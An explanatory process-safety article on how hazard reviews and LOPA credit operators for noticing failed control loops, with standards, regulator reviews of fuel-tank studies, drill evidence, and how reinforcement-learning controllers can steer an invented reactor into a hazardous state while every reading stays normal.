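# Operator detection of controller malfunction as a credited safeguard in process hazard reviews

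## How hazard reviews count on the operator to notice a failed control loop

A process hazard review is a structured search for ways a chemical plant, refinery or similar site could injure people or release its contents. A team of engineers and operators goes through the plant one section at a time, asks what could go wrong, and writes down what would keep each failure from causing an accident. Many of the failures start in the control system, since automatic controllers regulate most of a plant's temperatures, pressures, levels and flows. Teams often list the control room operator as a safeguard against a failed controller, expecting the operator to notice the problem and correct it. Some teams also take a detection credit for this safeguard, which is a reduction, usually tenfold, in the estimated frequency of the accident.

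### Control loops, alarms and the control room

In a control loop, a sensor measures a quantity such as reactor temperature. A controller compares the reading with a target, called the setpoint, and calculates a correction. A valve makes the correction, for instance by letting more cooling water through, and the sensor then measures the result. Most controllers use a fixed formula called PID (proportional-integral-derivative), which adds terms for the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. An operator who knows the plant can usually predict the outcome, such as the cooling valve opening when the temperature rises above its setpoint.

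Loops like this make up most of the basic process control system (BPCS), the ordinary control system that runs the plant. A hazardous plant often has a second system, the safety instrumented system (SIS), with its own sensors, logic and valves. It acts only when a reading crosses a limit, bringing the plant to a safe state, typically by cutting off a feed or a source of heat. The engineering firm Kenexis calls the SIS the "last line of defense" in its training course *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)*.

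Alarms come between the control loops and the safety instrumented system (SIS). HSE, Britain's safety regulator, says their purpose is to alert operators to departures from normal limits and to other abnormal events that need timely action or assessment. If the operator responds well, the SIS does not have to act. The alarm system may share sensors, computers and screens with the control loops, so a fault in the shared equipment could disable both a loop and the alarm that should reveal its failure.

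In the 1970s, Lees observed in *The Contribution of the Control System to Loss Prevention* that as automation spread, operators were left with monitoring the process and dealing with faults. He wrote that designers studied the hardware in detail but rarely analysed what they were asking of the operator. Yet they relied on the operator to check the control system itself, which the hardware of the time did poorly. Lees thought the operator gave the system a "self-checking and self-repairing capability".

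Operators do that checking alongside a lot of other work. At the BP refinery near Toledo, Ohio, one person typically watched the control-room consoles for five process units and a flare, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's accident report (CSB, 2024).

### One row of a HAZOP

The most common form of hazard review is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. The chemical company ICI laid the basis for it in 1963 (Haugen and Rausand, *Risk Assessment 9. HAZOP*). The team picks a section of the plant, states what it is meant to do, and combines a short list of guide words (no, more, less, reverse and so on) with the relevant physical quantities. For example, "more" and "temperature" give the deviation "temperature too high". The team records each deviation in one or more rows of a worksheet.

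Take an invented reactor, cooled by water, into which a pump feeds a reagent that reacts and gives off heat. One row for it might read:

| Guide word | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More | Temperature too high | Temperature control loop fails and closes the cooling valve | Reaction speeds up, pressure rises, vessel may burst | High-temperature alarm; relief valve; operator notices and stops the feed |

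The team fills in the row from left to right. It asks what could cause the deviation, finds the failed loop, and then follows the consequence to its end as though nothing intervened. Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental methods in chemical engineering*, tell teams to leave out existing protective systems when they judge how bad the outcome would be. The team considers protection only when it reaches the last column.

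"Operator notices" is a legitimate entry in the safeguards column of a HAZOP worksheet. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *LOPC Survey* (2023) repeats the industry's usual definition of a safeguard: any device, system or action likely to interrupt the chain of events or reduce its impact. Haugen and Rausand sort safeguards by what they do, and their first type, those that identify the deviation, includes "human operator detection" alongside detectors and alarms. The same cell can therefore list a relief valve that a workshop tests on a schedule and the hope that someone will be paying attention. HAZOP is a qualitative method, and nothing in the row requires the team to distinguish between the two.

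*Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) includes worksheet rows for a set of storage spheres in which the team marked which safeguards would deserve credit. In one row, an operator relying on the level indication fails to switch away from a nearly empty sphere in time. The team refused to credit that indication or its low-level alarm, remarking "Not independent (part of the cause)". It would credit a response to a different alarm, driven by the SIS's own level transmitter, because the operator would have more than an hour to switch tanks, but it first asked for a written guide and yearly practice.

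### How LOPA turns a safeguard into a number

To decide whether the safeguards in a row are enough, many companies carry its scenario over into a layer of protection analysis (LOPA). The calculation is a multiplication, accurate to about a factor of ten:

accident frequency = frequency of the cause × PFD of layer 1 × PFD of layer 2 × …

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that a layer fails when it is needed. A PFD of 0.1 means one failure in ten demands. The product may include only the PFDs of independent protection layers (IPLs), which are safeguards that can each stop the scenario alone, are independent of the cause and of the other layers, and can be audited.

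In Kenexis's simplest worked example, a control loop fails once in ten years, an operator misses or mishandles the response one time in ten, and a check valve fails one time in ten. That gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 accidents per year, or one in a thousand years. The company in the example tolerates one in ten thousand years, so the plant still needs a tenfold reduction, or a hundredfold reduction if the review doesn't credit the operator.

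The first two numbers are conventions. HSE does not accept a claimed failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour for a control system that was not designed and managed as a safety system. That limit is about 0.09 failures per year (8,760 hours), close to the customary 0.1. HSE gives 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator will fail to take the correct action in a well-designed system, and 0.01 as the best achievable with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training.

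The amount of measurement behind the operator's figure differs between noticing an alarm and responding to it. Bridges and colleagues report 98 drills at three companies in which operators had to carry out the response to a critical alarm within the time allowed, and every operator succeeded. But each drill began when a supervisor handed the operator a card describing the alarm, so, as they point out, the drills did not measure the chance that an operator would miss the alarm.

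A failed loop can be a problem for the independence condition. *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA* (Beedle, 2020) shows how with a calculation for a vessel that could overfill and burst for either of two reasons.

- The level control loop fails, 0.1 times a year. The high-level alarm takes its signal from that same loop, so Beedle gives it a factor of 1, which is to say no credit. A pressure loop in the same BPCS also gets 1. A relief valve gets 0.01, and a further 0.1 allows for the chance that anyone is standing nearby. The product is 0.0001 a year.
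- An operator makes a mistake while filling the vessel by hand, 0.2 times a year. Now the level loop is not the cause, and its alarm earns the usual 0.1. So does the pressure loop. The relief valve gets 0.01 again, and somebody is certainly nearby. The product is 0.00002 a year.

The total is 0.00012 a year against a target of one in a million, so the SIS must have a PFD of at most 0.0083. That requires SIL 2, the second of the four grades of safety system. If the team had carelessly given the alarm its 0.1 in the first case too, the total would have dropped to 0.00003, the maximum PFD would have risen to 0.033, and a cheaper SIL 1 system would have appeared to be enough.

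LOPA also requires the available response time, which runs from the first detectable sign of trouble to the last moment at which action can still prevent the accident. Bridges and colleagues divide the operator's task into detection, decision and response, which must all fit within that time. Detection may take seconds with an alarm, but they put it at four hours or more if the plant relies on someone walking round every four hours. If no sign appears until the accident is unavoidable, the available response time is zero.

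### Alarms, trends and mismatches

"Operator notices" can mean at least three different things, and a worksheet seldom records which.

The simplest way for an operator to notice a failed control loop is through an alarm. When a reading crosses a preset limit, a horn sounds or a line flashes on the screen, so the operator does not have to be looking for the fault. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* describes this as a chain of a sensor, an annunciator, a person's response and the equipment through which that person acts. Kenexis wants credit to rest on an "annunciated alarm, not just an indication". The September 2022 fire at the Toledo refinery shows that noticing the alarm is only a small part of the chain. The level in a fuel gas drum had begun to rise by 6:09 p.m., and by 6:16 the board operator had seen the alarm and radioed the field. Operators outside tried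 to drain the drum, but naphtha reached the ground, and at about 6:46 the vapour caught fire and killed two of them. The CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2024) records the board's demand that the refinery's hazard reviews include safeguards against overfilling that "do not rely solely on human intervention".

An operator may also notice a trend before any limit is crossed, such as a temperature that has crept up two degrees since lunch or a valve that has been opening a little further every hour. To do this, the operator needs a display that shows past readings, and has to look at it and remember what the trend line should look like. Lees cited work showing that paper chart recorders were especially valuable for spotting faulty instruments when the signs were not obvious. Engineers still rely on operators to notice trends. Beedle argues that the customary failure rate for control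 loops is rather high, partly because gradual drift is more common than sudden failure and often leaves operators "ample time" to detect and correct it. This is reasonable for drifting instruments, but only if someone can see the drift.

The third way is to notice a mismatch between two readings that each look fine alone but cannot both be right. For example, a valve is almost fully open while the flow meter behind it shows a trickle, or the level in a vessel stays constant although more liquid enters than leaves. Lees mentions computer checks, already under development in the 1970s, that compared flow with valve stem position or used mass balances. An operator can make the same comparisons by eye, but this is the most demanding of the three ways because the operator has to think of doing it.

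### Learned controllers

The controllers discussed so far follow a fixed formula. A learned controller instead gets its behaviour from training on data or in simulation. The usual method in process plants is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, mostly on a simulator, and adjusts itself to lower an accumulated penalty for things such as wasted energy or distance from a target. The result is a policy, which *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes as a mapping from the state of the process to the controls. While a PID controller typically responds to one error, a policy may respond to dozens of readings at once, through a function no engineer wrote. The survey notes that standard reinforcement learning does not by itself guarantee stability or accurate setpoint tracking,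 both of which control engineers expect of an ordinary loop.

Engineers connect such a controller to a plant in one of two ways.

In the first arrangement, the learned controller writes setpoints for ordinary loops, which still move the valves. Gu (2026), in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a version of this on a simulated industrial process, using reinforcement learning to find good operating parameters and a simple PID controller to carry them out. The arrangement is attractive because the last step remains familiar. But it makes a fault harder to notice, because a healthy loop holds a bad setpoint as tightly as a good one, and the reading matches its target on the screen either way.

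In the second, the learned controller moves the valves directly. Yokogawa (2023), a Japanese automation company, announced that the chemical maker ENEOS Materials had formally adopted its learned controller after nearly a year's trial on a distillation column. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), coverage that Yokogawa sponsored, reports that operators had been adjusting two valves on the column about every 15 minutes to keep the level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. For six months they reviewed the controller's recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. The controller then took over the valves, ran for 35 days without a manual takeover in early 2022, and has been in routine use for more than four years since. ENEOS kept rule-based limits around it along with the existing alarms and interlocks, and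 operators can switch it off. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports that several such controllers together run acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia.

An operator who adjusts two valves on the ENEOS column every 15 minutes also looks at the column each time. Once the controller makes the adjustments, looking at the column becomes a separate task.

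### The example reactor in its normal state

The reactor in the worksheet row above and its numbers are invented, and the numbers are round enough to follow by hand. The reactor holds 1,000 kg of liquid, a mass treated as constant, with a heat capacity of 2 kJ per kilogram per degree. Its temperature setpoint is 80 °C. Reagent flows in at 100 kg/h, and each kilogram releases 1,000 kJ when it reacts.

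The reagent does not react the instant it arrives. At 80 °C the reaction consumes it at a rate of k = 2 per hour, meaning that the amount consumed per hour is twice the amount present. If m is the unreacted reagent in the vessel, in kilograms, then

rate of change of m = 100 − 2m

and m stops changing when 2m = 100, at 50 kg. With less than that in the vessel, reagent arrives faster than the reaction uses it up, and m grows; with more, m shrinks. After any disturbance the gap to the steady value halves about every 21 minutes.

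In the steady state, the reaction uses 100 kg/h of reagent, the same rate at which the pump delivers it. At 1,000 kJ/kg, this releases 100 MJ/h, so the cooling system, which can remove up to 200 MJ/h, runs at half capacity. These figures ignore the heat needed to warm the feed and any reagent that leaves the vessel unreacted. Warming the contents by one degree takes 2 MJ, so if heat release and cooling differ by 2 MJ/h, the temperature changes by one degree an hour.

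If all 50 kg of unreacted reagent reacted with the cooling off and the feed stopped, it would release 50 MJ and warm the contents from 80 to 105 °C.

The operator has low and high temperature alarms at 70 °C and 90 °C, and a feed alarm at 120 kg/h. On an ordinary day the screen shows 80 °C and 100 kg/h, well within all three limits. No instrument measures the unreacted reagent, so the screen doesn't show the 50 kg, and an operator could find it only by calculation.

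## What an operator response must show before it earns credit

The last safeguard in the reactor's worksheet row is "operator notices and stops the feed". A LOPA team that gives it a PFD of 0.1 is claiming that the operator will do both in time on at least nine occasions out of ten.

Two sets of rules apply to that claim. IEC 61511, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, limits what a team may claim for an ordinary control system and the alarms that run through it. The 2015 guidelines from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), a division of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, set conditions for the human response. Bridges (2017), in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, repeats these conditions and adds validation methods, which carry less authority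 because CCPS cut them from the guidelines before publication.

### An alarm or a reading

IEC (2003) drew a plant's protection as rings around the process. Operator supervision is in the innermost ring, beside the BPCS, as part of normal control. "Process alarms with operator corrective action" are in the next ring out, among the layers that prevent accidents. In this scheme, an operator who watches the screens is helping to run the plant, and becomes a preventive layer when an alarm requires a particular action.

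The CCPS tradition is a little less strict. Bridges and Clark (2011), in *LOPA and Human Reliability*, want initial training and drills on annunciated deviations, but they also count responses to "troubling readings and sample results" as possible protection layers. A reading without an alarm is harder to credit, mainly because detection takes longer. For a laboratory result, the detection time includes at least one full sampling interval, plus the time to take the sample, analyse it and report the result.

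A reading also needs a stated limit at which the operator must act. Bridges does not let a team rely on expert judgement alone if the operator has to respond without explicit criteria and instructions. So a level that someone must read every hour, and act on above a stated value, might qualify if there is enough time to respond, but "operator notices" specifies neither the reading nor the value.

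### Independence from the failed loop

Under the CCPS conditions, no single failure may disable two protection layers. Bridges applies this rule to the entire path of each layer, including the valves and narrow pipes that connect an instrument to the vessel.

In the example reactor, the temperature loop can fail in two ways that look identical in the worksheet, but the alarm detects only one of them. If the cooling valve sticks shut, the sensor still works and the 90 °C alarm sounds. If the sensor sticks one degree below the setpoint, the controller keeps closing the valve to warm the vessel, and the alarm stays silent because it uses the same sensor. A team that wants credit for the alarm in both cases needs a second temperature sensor.

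The person responding must also be independent of the cause. If an operator's mistake caused the problem, the team can't count on the same operator to correct it, since the fatigue, distraction or faulty instructions behind the mistake are probably still there. Bridges and Clark extend this to the whole workgroup, including supervisors, because people who work together quickly come to trust one another. They allow an exception if the second chance to catch the mistake comes at a different place, much later, or with a repeating alarm.

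The current edition of IEC 61511, from 2016, allows at most two elements of a scenario to run through the control system (BPCS). Ed Marszal, the president of Kenexis and a member of the American committee that works on the standard, explained the rule in a podcast recorded in January 2025. A team may credit two protection layers in the BPCS, or only one if the BPCS itself caused the trouble.

Marszal's example is a fired heater, in which a burner heats liquid flowing through tubes. The flow control loop fails, the flow drops and the tubes begin to overheat. The control system might respond with a tube-wall temperature alarm, which an operator answers, and an automatic function that turns the burner down to its minimum. Together with the failed loop, that makes three elements, which is one too many. The team can therefore credit only one of the two responses, probably the alarm, because the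 automatic function is likely to use the same flow sensor as the failed loop.

As a rule of thumb, he accepts a shared central processor but wants separate sensors, input cards, output cards and final devices such as valves. A standby controller does not help, because it shares firmware and other parts with the main one and takes over only if the system detects that the main one has failed. A learned controller running inside the BPCS would take the first of the two places, like any other loop.

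Drawings do not always show which functions share components. In its safety bulletin *Overfill of vapour recovery units*, HSE tells sites to physically examine the control system, identify which safety functions, including high-priority alarms, depend on the BPCS, and compare the findings with the HAZOP and LOPA.

### A written response, practice and enough time

The operator also needs written instructions. These are usually a troubleshooting guide, since nobody can predict the state of the rest of the plant when the alarm sounds. Bridges says the guide should cover the immediate action, how to decide whether the alarm is real, how to find and fix the cause, and how to work around the problem if that fails. Much of this can come directly from the HAZOP. For example, if a worksheet lists isolation valves as a safeguard, isolating the vessel becomes a step in the guide.

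Bridges and Clark assume a 100% chance that an operator will omit a step, or get it substantially wrong, if the step is missing from the written procedure, initial training or regular practice. This convention is surely too pessimistic about experienced operators, but it puts the burden of proof on the site.

Practice usually means one drill per operator per alarm per year, which can be too little under Bridges's formula. He starts from an error rate of 0.0008 for a task that people practise several times a day, and multiplies it by factors such as fatigue and communication. In his worked example, slight fatigue doubles the rate, the lack of rules for spoken communication triples it, and practising only twice a year raises it more than sixteenfold. The result is 0.079, just low enough for the 0.1 credit. Practising once a year would raise it to about 0.12, which is too high for the credit.

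Published minimums for operator response time differ. Bridges and Clark allow a PFD of 0.1 if the operator has at least 20 minutes to detect, diagnose and respond, and report that some companies accept 10 or even 5 minutes when everything happens in the control room. Bridges asks for more than 10 minutes if someone has to go out into the plant and more than 5 if not. He also prefers this minimum to be no more than half the time available before the accident, so a response in the field would need more than 20 minutes to be available.

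Within the allowance, he sets aside 5 minutes for deciding what to do in a simple unit with a clear alarm and a troubleshooting guide, and 10 minutes in a complex one. He gives no figure for "diagnosis of a novel fault situation" and rules out any credit for it in LOPA. When a controller fails in an unfamiliar way, the operator may well work out what is wrong, but under his rule the response earns no LOPA credit, however much time there is.

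The last condition is an audit to check that the drills took place, the records exist and the results support the claimed PFD. The audit is typically due after the first year and every five years after that.

### The arithmetic of 0.1

Under IEC 61511, a company cannot claim fewer than 10⁻⁵ failures per hour (about 0.09 a year) for an ordinary control system unless it has designed the system to the standard, and HSE has adopted this limit. Kenexis calls the sentence that sets this limit probably the most argued-over in the standard, since any company that claims a lower rate has in effect declared its control loop to be safety equipment.

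A second limit applies to the risk reduction claimed for the BPCS when it is a protection layer. The 2003 edition required this to be "below 10", which taken literally excludes a PFD of exactly 0.1. The 2016 edition, as Kenexis quotes it, has "less than or equal to 10". Under this limit and the first, the team cannot estimate fewer than about 0.009 accidents a year from a failed loop followed by one alarm through the BPCS, before counting other layers.

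The customary 0.1 probability of failure on demand has to cover equipment as well as people. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* (2013), a conference paper, calculates in an example that the sensor, logic, screen and final valve together contribute 0.045 with ordinary BPCS hardware and 0.024 with SIL-rated hardware. With BPCS hardware, this leaves roughly 0.055 for all human failures combined, from missing the alarm to closing the wrong valve. Bridges and Clark expect about 0.05 from operators when all the human factors are at their best, so 0.1 is close to the best case for an alarm in the BPCS. With HSE's typical figure of 0.1 for the operator alone, the total would be about 0.14.

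The hardware figures also rule out a PFD of 0.01, even for a perfect operator. Bridges and Clark describe an operator who responds to a high-temperature alarm on a tank of monomer, which could react out of control, by having water sprayed on the tank. Their multipliers give 0.047 if the operator has to radio a colleague to start the spray, and 0.005 if the operator can start it from the control room and watch it on video. They conclude that 0.01 should be valid in the second case, but the multipliers cover only human error, not hardware failure.

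The conference paper also recommends a PFD of no less than 0.5 if the site has not reviewed its alarms one by one or cannot show that the alarm system performs adequately. This cuts the credit from tenfold to twofold. Where operators face frequent false alarms or floods of them, it may be better to give no credit.

### How detection credit entered the fuel tank studies

After the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, British fuel storage companies sent HSE their LOPA studies of tank overfilling. HSE passed 15 of them to its Health and Safety Laboratory, where Chambers, Wilday and Turner examined seven in detail. They published the results, without company names, as *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (RR716, 2009). They worked only from the documents and accepted the stated facts about each site, so they assessed the reasoning in the studies, not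 the safety of the tanks.

At most of these sites, a gauge measured the level and an operator stopped the transfer. If the gauge failed, the operator would keep seeing a reading that seemed normal. Two of the companies dealt with this by multiplying.

Company A, which received kerosene and ethanol from ships, assumed that the gauge fails 0.1 times a year. For ethanol, it multiplied this by 0.008, the fraction of the year in which a tank is filling, and by 0.1 for "operator fails to detect tank level system failure". The product is 0.00008 a year, or once in 12,500 years. The company had included operator detection in the frequency of the cause, where nobody would ask for an alarm, a procedure or a drill to support it.

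Chambers and colleagues accepted the filling time as common practice. They objected to the second 0.1 because the failure rate might already include the operator, because the product of the two fell below the IEC limit, and because the company had copied the value from a table in the standard without showing that it suited the site. The first objection became stronger later in 2009, when an industry group with the regulator issued guidance for fuel depots. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) quotes the guidance as saying that the BPCS includes the operators who normally control the level, the alarms and the response to them. Under that definition, a team that multiplies the BPCS failure rate by the chance that the operator misses the failure counts the operator twice.

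Company B stored petrol and counted the detection of a wrong gauge reading as part of a protection layer. It took a PFD of 0.017 for the gauge and multiplied it by 0.021, the chance that a supervisor fails to notice the wrong reading during hourly checks. This reduced the gauge's contribution to the layer's failures from one demand in 58 to about one in 2,800. Nearly all of the layer's total PFD of 0.079 came from the chance that the supervisor would fail to act. Chambers and colleagues answered that the company could not claim a PFD below 0.1 for the layer, that the reliability data belonged to a different make of controller, and that there was no mention in the study of a formal, auditable procedure for the supervisor's tasks. The 0.021 also presents a practical difficulty, because a supervisor needs something to compare a level reading with to see that it is wrong, whereas a high reading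 is obvious at a glance.

The same company took credit for someone noticing the spill itself. An operator walked round the site every two hours, so the chance of missing a leak for its first 30 minutes was 90/120, or 0.75. Two hydrocarbon detectors would lower this to 0.019, but the company had not yet installed them, so the reviewers required the company to use 0.75 until it did.

Company B's study shows how much such choices can matter. With values that the reviewers thought more realistic, the calculated accident frequency rose about twentyfold, from 0.00038 to 0.008 a year, and the required safety system went from SIL 2 to SIL 3. But the reviewers suspected that the company had been too pessimistic about other human errors, so they settled on at least SIL 2.

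The other five studies treated the operator in a variety of ways:

| Company | Credit for the operator | Reviewers' response |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.1 for answering alarms; nothing for patrols or for staff watching the gauge | No justification for the 0.1 |
| D | 0.1 for detecting a failed gauge, then 0.19 for a separate alarm | The same operator does both, so the alarm is not independent for this cause |
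| E | 0.1 for the gauge's alarm and 0.085 for a second alarm | The same operator answers both, so one has to go |
| F | 0.1 for control system, alarms and operator together | The study already counts gauge failure as a cause |
| G | 0.3 for answering the gauge's alarms | A failed gauge disables its alarms; the study also counts poor monitoring as a cause |

Company D's analysis also shows how multiplying probabilities can produce a very low frequency. For the case of a ship carrying too much fuel, the company multiplied the number of deliveries by the chances of two paperwork and checking errors, a tank operator missing the rising level (0.75), a second operator missing it on the gauge (0.001), and the fuel going to one particular tank out of nine. The result was 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ a year, or one overfill in 300 million years. The two operators might both rely on the same gauge, in which case their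 errors would not be independent.

Chambers and colleagues thought some claims could be reasonable. Company A gave each of its two protection layers a PFD of 0.19 because it assumed that a layer fails if either the hardware (0.1) or the operator (0.1) fails, which gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. The reviewers thought this might be reasonable as a minimum, although the company had no evidence for either 0.1. Leaving aside the double counting, they also found Company G's 0.3 for alarm response reasonable if the operator has nothing else to do at the time. PFDs of 0.19 and 0.3 are more cautious than the usual 0.1 and amount to about a fivefold and a threefold reduction in risk.

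### Later reviews and a standard for alarms below SIS level

The 2009 guidance was meant to correct these faults, and HSE and its partner regulators then asked 50 sites for new studies. Chambers and Pearson found better supporting evidence in some of them, but also many of the same errors. Some teams still credited a gauge's high-level alarm when the failure of that gauge was the cause. Others credited a single component, such as a sensor, with a failure rate below the IEC limit, which applies to the whole loop. In one study, a second operator confirmed the gauge reading by dipping the tank, and the team multiplied the 0.001 error probabilities for the two operators to get one in a million. But two people who work together are likely to make related mistakes, and HSE's specialists regard even a single 0.001 as very low and in need of strong evidence.

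Several studies described an "independent alarm layer" as a detector and an alarm, but left out who would respond and how the flow would stop. The regulators had asked each site to list who took part in its LOPA, and none of the lists included a human factors specialist.

According to Rankin (2026), hazard reviews had for decades credited instrumented layers below the level of an SIS, although no dedicated consensus standard covered them. The International Society of Automation (ISA) filled that gap in late 2025 with ANSI/ISA-84.91.03, on "low integrity protection layers". Processing Magazine's *ISA-84.91.03* reports that companies had often failed to apply formal change management, bypass control, testing or documentation to these functions, and that the standard provides a framework for managing them throughout their life. SIS-TECH's *A New Standard*, a course announcement, applies the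 term to any instrumented layer that provides needed risk reduction without the performance of an SIS. By that definition, an alarm credited in a LOPA would qualify, but an operator spotting a drifting trend without an alarm would not, because there is no instrumented function to test.

### What drills with cards measure

The most direct way to validate a human response is to have people perform it. Three companies did this in the 98 alarm-card drills, at plants in the United States, Canada and Malaysia. Bridges and Clark report that a supervisor or engineer picked the operator at random, usually with little warning, and that the card stated the time allowed. The operator then carried out the response, going into the plant where necessary, while the supervisor or engineer timed it. Average times for the twelve alarms ranged from 2.2 to 7 minutes, against limits of 10 to 30 minutes.

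If the 98 successes are independent samples of a single error rate, that rate is below about 3%, with 95% confidence. Bridges and Clark suggest doubling the error rate to allow for the stress of a real event, which gives 6%, still within 0.1. However, these estimates depend heavily on pooling the drills. Several alarms had only five drills each, and five successes alone cannot rule out an error rate of 45%.

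A full programme takes less time than many companies fear. With 20 operators and 130 credited responses, testing every operator on every response once a year takes 2,600 drills of about ten minutes each, or some 22 hours per operator. If the responses are similar enough to form one group, a random sample of 131 drills is enough. The whole group loses its credit if eight or more drills fail, or four or more after the allowance for stress.

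But the card replaces the first step of the task. In a real event, the operator has to notice the alarm, perhaps among dozens of others, and take it seriously. If operators notice an alarm 85% of the time and then always respond correctly, every card drill will succeed, but the true PFD will be at least 0.15.

Some evidence does include detection. Bridges and Clark cite tests at US nuclear plants, where operators who requalified every year detected, diagnosed and dealt with an event within ten minutes of the alarm at least 90% of the time. They point out that nuclear control rooms always have several operators, while many chemical plants do not. Staff at the sites that ran drills suggested using simulators to include detection and diagnosis in the same test.

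A card is even less useful for a failure that sets off no alarm, because someone would have to write on it that the temperature controller is at fault, which is what the operator would have had to find out.

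## How a learned controller can fail with every reading in its normal range

Hazard reviews usually record a controller failure as an output that goes too high, goes too low or freezes. In the example reactor's worksheet row, the loop closes the cooling valve. With no cooling, the reaction's 100 MJ/h of heat warms the vessel by at least 50 °C an hour, and the 90 °C alarm sounds in under 12 minutes. If the loop opens the valve fully, the temperature falls about as fast towards the 70 °C alarm. A frozen output can go unnoticed for longer, but the next change in the feed or the cooling water will usually push the temperature away from its setpoint.

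In all of these cases the loop has stopped regulating the temperature. A learned controller can also fail while regulating well, by steering the plant smoothly to a state it should not be in. This is an in-range failure, a malfunction during which the displayed readings stay within normal limits and their trends look plausible.

### The reactor at 72 °C and 115 kg/h

Suppose a learned controller chooses the example reactor's setpoints and ordinary control loops hold them. The controller lowers the temperature setpoint from 80 to 72 °C and raises the feed setpoint from 100 to 115 kg/h. The nearest alarms are at 70 °C and 120 kg/h, so neither sounds, and both readings settle exactly on their new setpoints.

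The reaction is slower in a cooler vessel. How much slower depends on its activation energy, which measures how strongly the rate responds to temperature. With an activation energy of 100 kJ/mol, the standard (Arrhenius) formula gives

k at 72 °C = 2 × exp[−(100,000 / 8.314) × (1/345.15 − 1/353.15)] ≈ 0.91 per hour

where 8.314 is the gas constant and the temperatures are in kelvin. The balance for the unreacted reagent m becomes

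rate of change of m = 115 − 0.91m

At first the reaction consumes only 45 kg/h while the pump delivers 115, so m climbs from 50 kg towards a new steady value of about 127 kg. If the temperature change is treated as instantaneous, then after t hours

m = 127 − 77 × exp(−0.91t)

| Time since the change | Unreacted reagent | Heat release at 72 °C | Heat release if the vessel returned to 80 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
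| 0 | 50 kg | 45 MJ/h | 100 MJ/h |
| 30 minutes | 78 kg | 71 MJ/h | 156 MJ/h |
| 70 minutes | 100 kg | 91 MJ/h | 200 MJ/h |
| 2 hours | 114 kg | 104 MJ/h | 228 MJ/h |

After about 70 minutes, the vessel holds about 100 kg of reagent, enough to need the cooling system's full 200 MJ/h at 80 °C. The cooling load is still below its usual 100 MJ/h. But if the vessel holds more than 100 kg and quickly warms back to 80 °C, perhaps because someone restores the old setpoint, the reaction releases heat faster than the cooling can remove it. The temperature then keeps rising, which speeds up the reaction further. If the cooling failed completely and the feed stopped with 127 kg in the vessel, the reaction would heat the contents from 72 to about 135 °C. The same failure in normal operation would heat them to 105 °C.

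Most of the rise comes from the temperature change. At 72 °C and the old feed rate, m would settle at 110 kg, while at 80 °C and the new feed rate it would settle at 57.5 kg.

### Conditions missing from the training data

The best-known reason a learned controller could arrive at such a setting is that it has met conditions its training did not cover. Engineers can't let a half-trained controller experiment on a working plant, so they train it on a simulator or on past records. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, studied training from records alone, which is called offline reinforcement learning. They simulated a polymer reactor that gives off heat, ran it under ordinary controllers with randomly chosen tunings, and trained new controllers on the recordings.

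In a common form of reinforcement learning, the program estimates the long-term value of each action in each state and chooses the action with the highest estimate. If an action never appears in the records, nothing corrects a wrong estimate of its value. The program then tends to choose actions whose value it has overestimated, and the controller may act for a benefit that does not exist. Newer methods reduce this problem by keeping the controller close to actions in the records. Even so, the trained controllers that Durkin and colleagues used as a baseline had steady-state offsets, meaning that a reading settled at the wrong value. Adding a layer that corrected the controller's actions improved the results.

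Training on a simulator avoids the shortage of data, but it does not guarantee a usable controller. Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, trained 288 controllers to run a simulated industrial polymerisation reactor directly. Only 58 finished all 50 test batches. Of those, only two broke the process limits in less than 5% of the states they passed through, and the better one broke them in 1.54%. Engineers would reject such controllers in testing. By contrast, controllers that only adjusted the settings of an existing operating recipe and its PID loops broke no limits in the tests and finished a batch, on average, more than an hour sooner than a hand-tuned recipe.

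The chemical company Evonik wrote in November 2026 that historical data capture only a fraction of possible plant states. To train its models, it simulated more than a million operating scenarios. These fill many of the gaps, but they all come from the same physical description of the plant, so any side reaction missing from that description is also missing from every scenario.

### Hazards missing from the reward

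Reinforcement learning adjusts a controller to increase its total reward. If the reward leaves out a hazard, training does not penalize the controller for creating it. In the example reactor, the reward might increase with every kilogram of reagent fed, decrease with by-products, which form faster in a hot vessel, and drop sharply when a reading crosses an alarm limit. Running at 72 °C and 115 kg/h then earns a higher reward because it feeds more reagent, forms less by-product, and crosses no alarm limit. The reward deducts nothing for unreacted reagent.

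Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the institute that developed Yokogawa's algorithm with the company, says the key to reinforcement learning is the design of the reward. A hazardous quantity can be missing from both the reward and the controller's inputs, as it is in the reactor of Durkin and colleagues. A runaway can begin there at about 365 K, ten degrees above the highest setpoint, if the vessel contains enough initiator, the substance that starts the polymerisation. But the controller receives no measurement of the initiator. Its reward depends on errors in temperature and polymer concentration, with a penalty for a runaway that applies only once the temperature error exceeds 50 degrees.

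Brandner and Lucia avoided this gap in their reactor by including limits on the accumulated feed and on the adiabatic temperature, the temperature the contents would reach if the remaining reagent reacted without cooling. Their simulator can calculate both, but the designers of the example reactor would have to estimate the unreacted reagent before they could put it into a reward.

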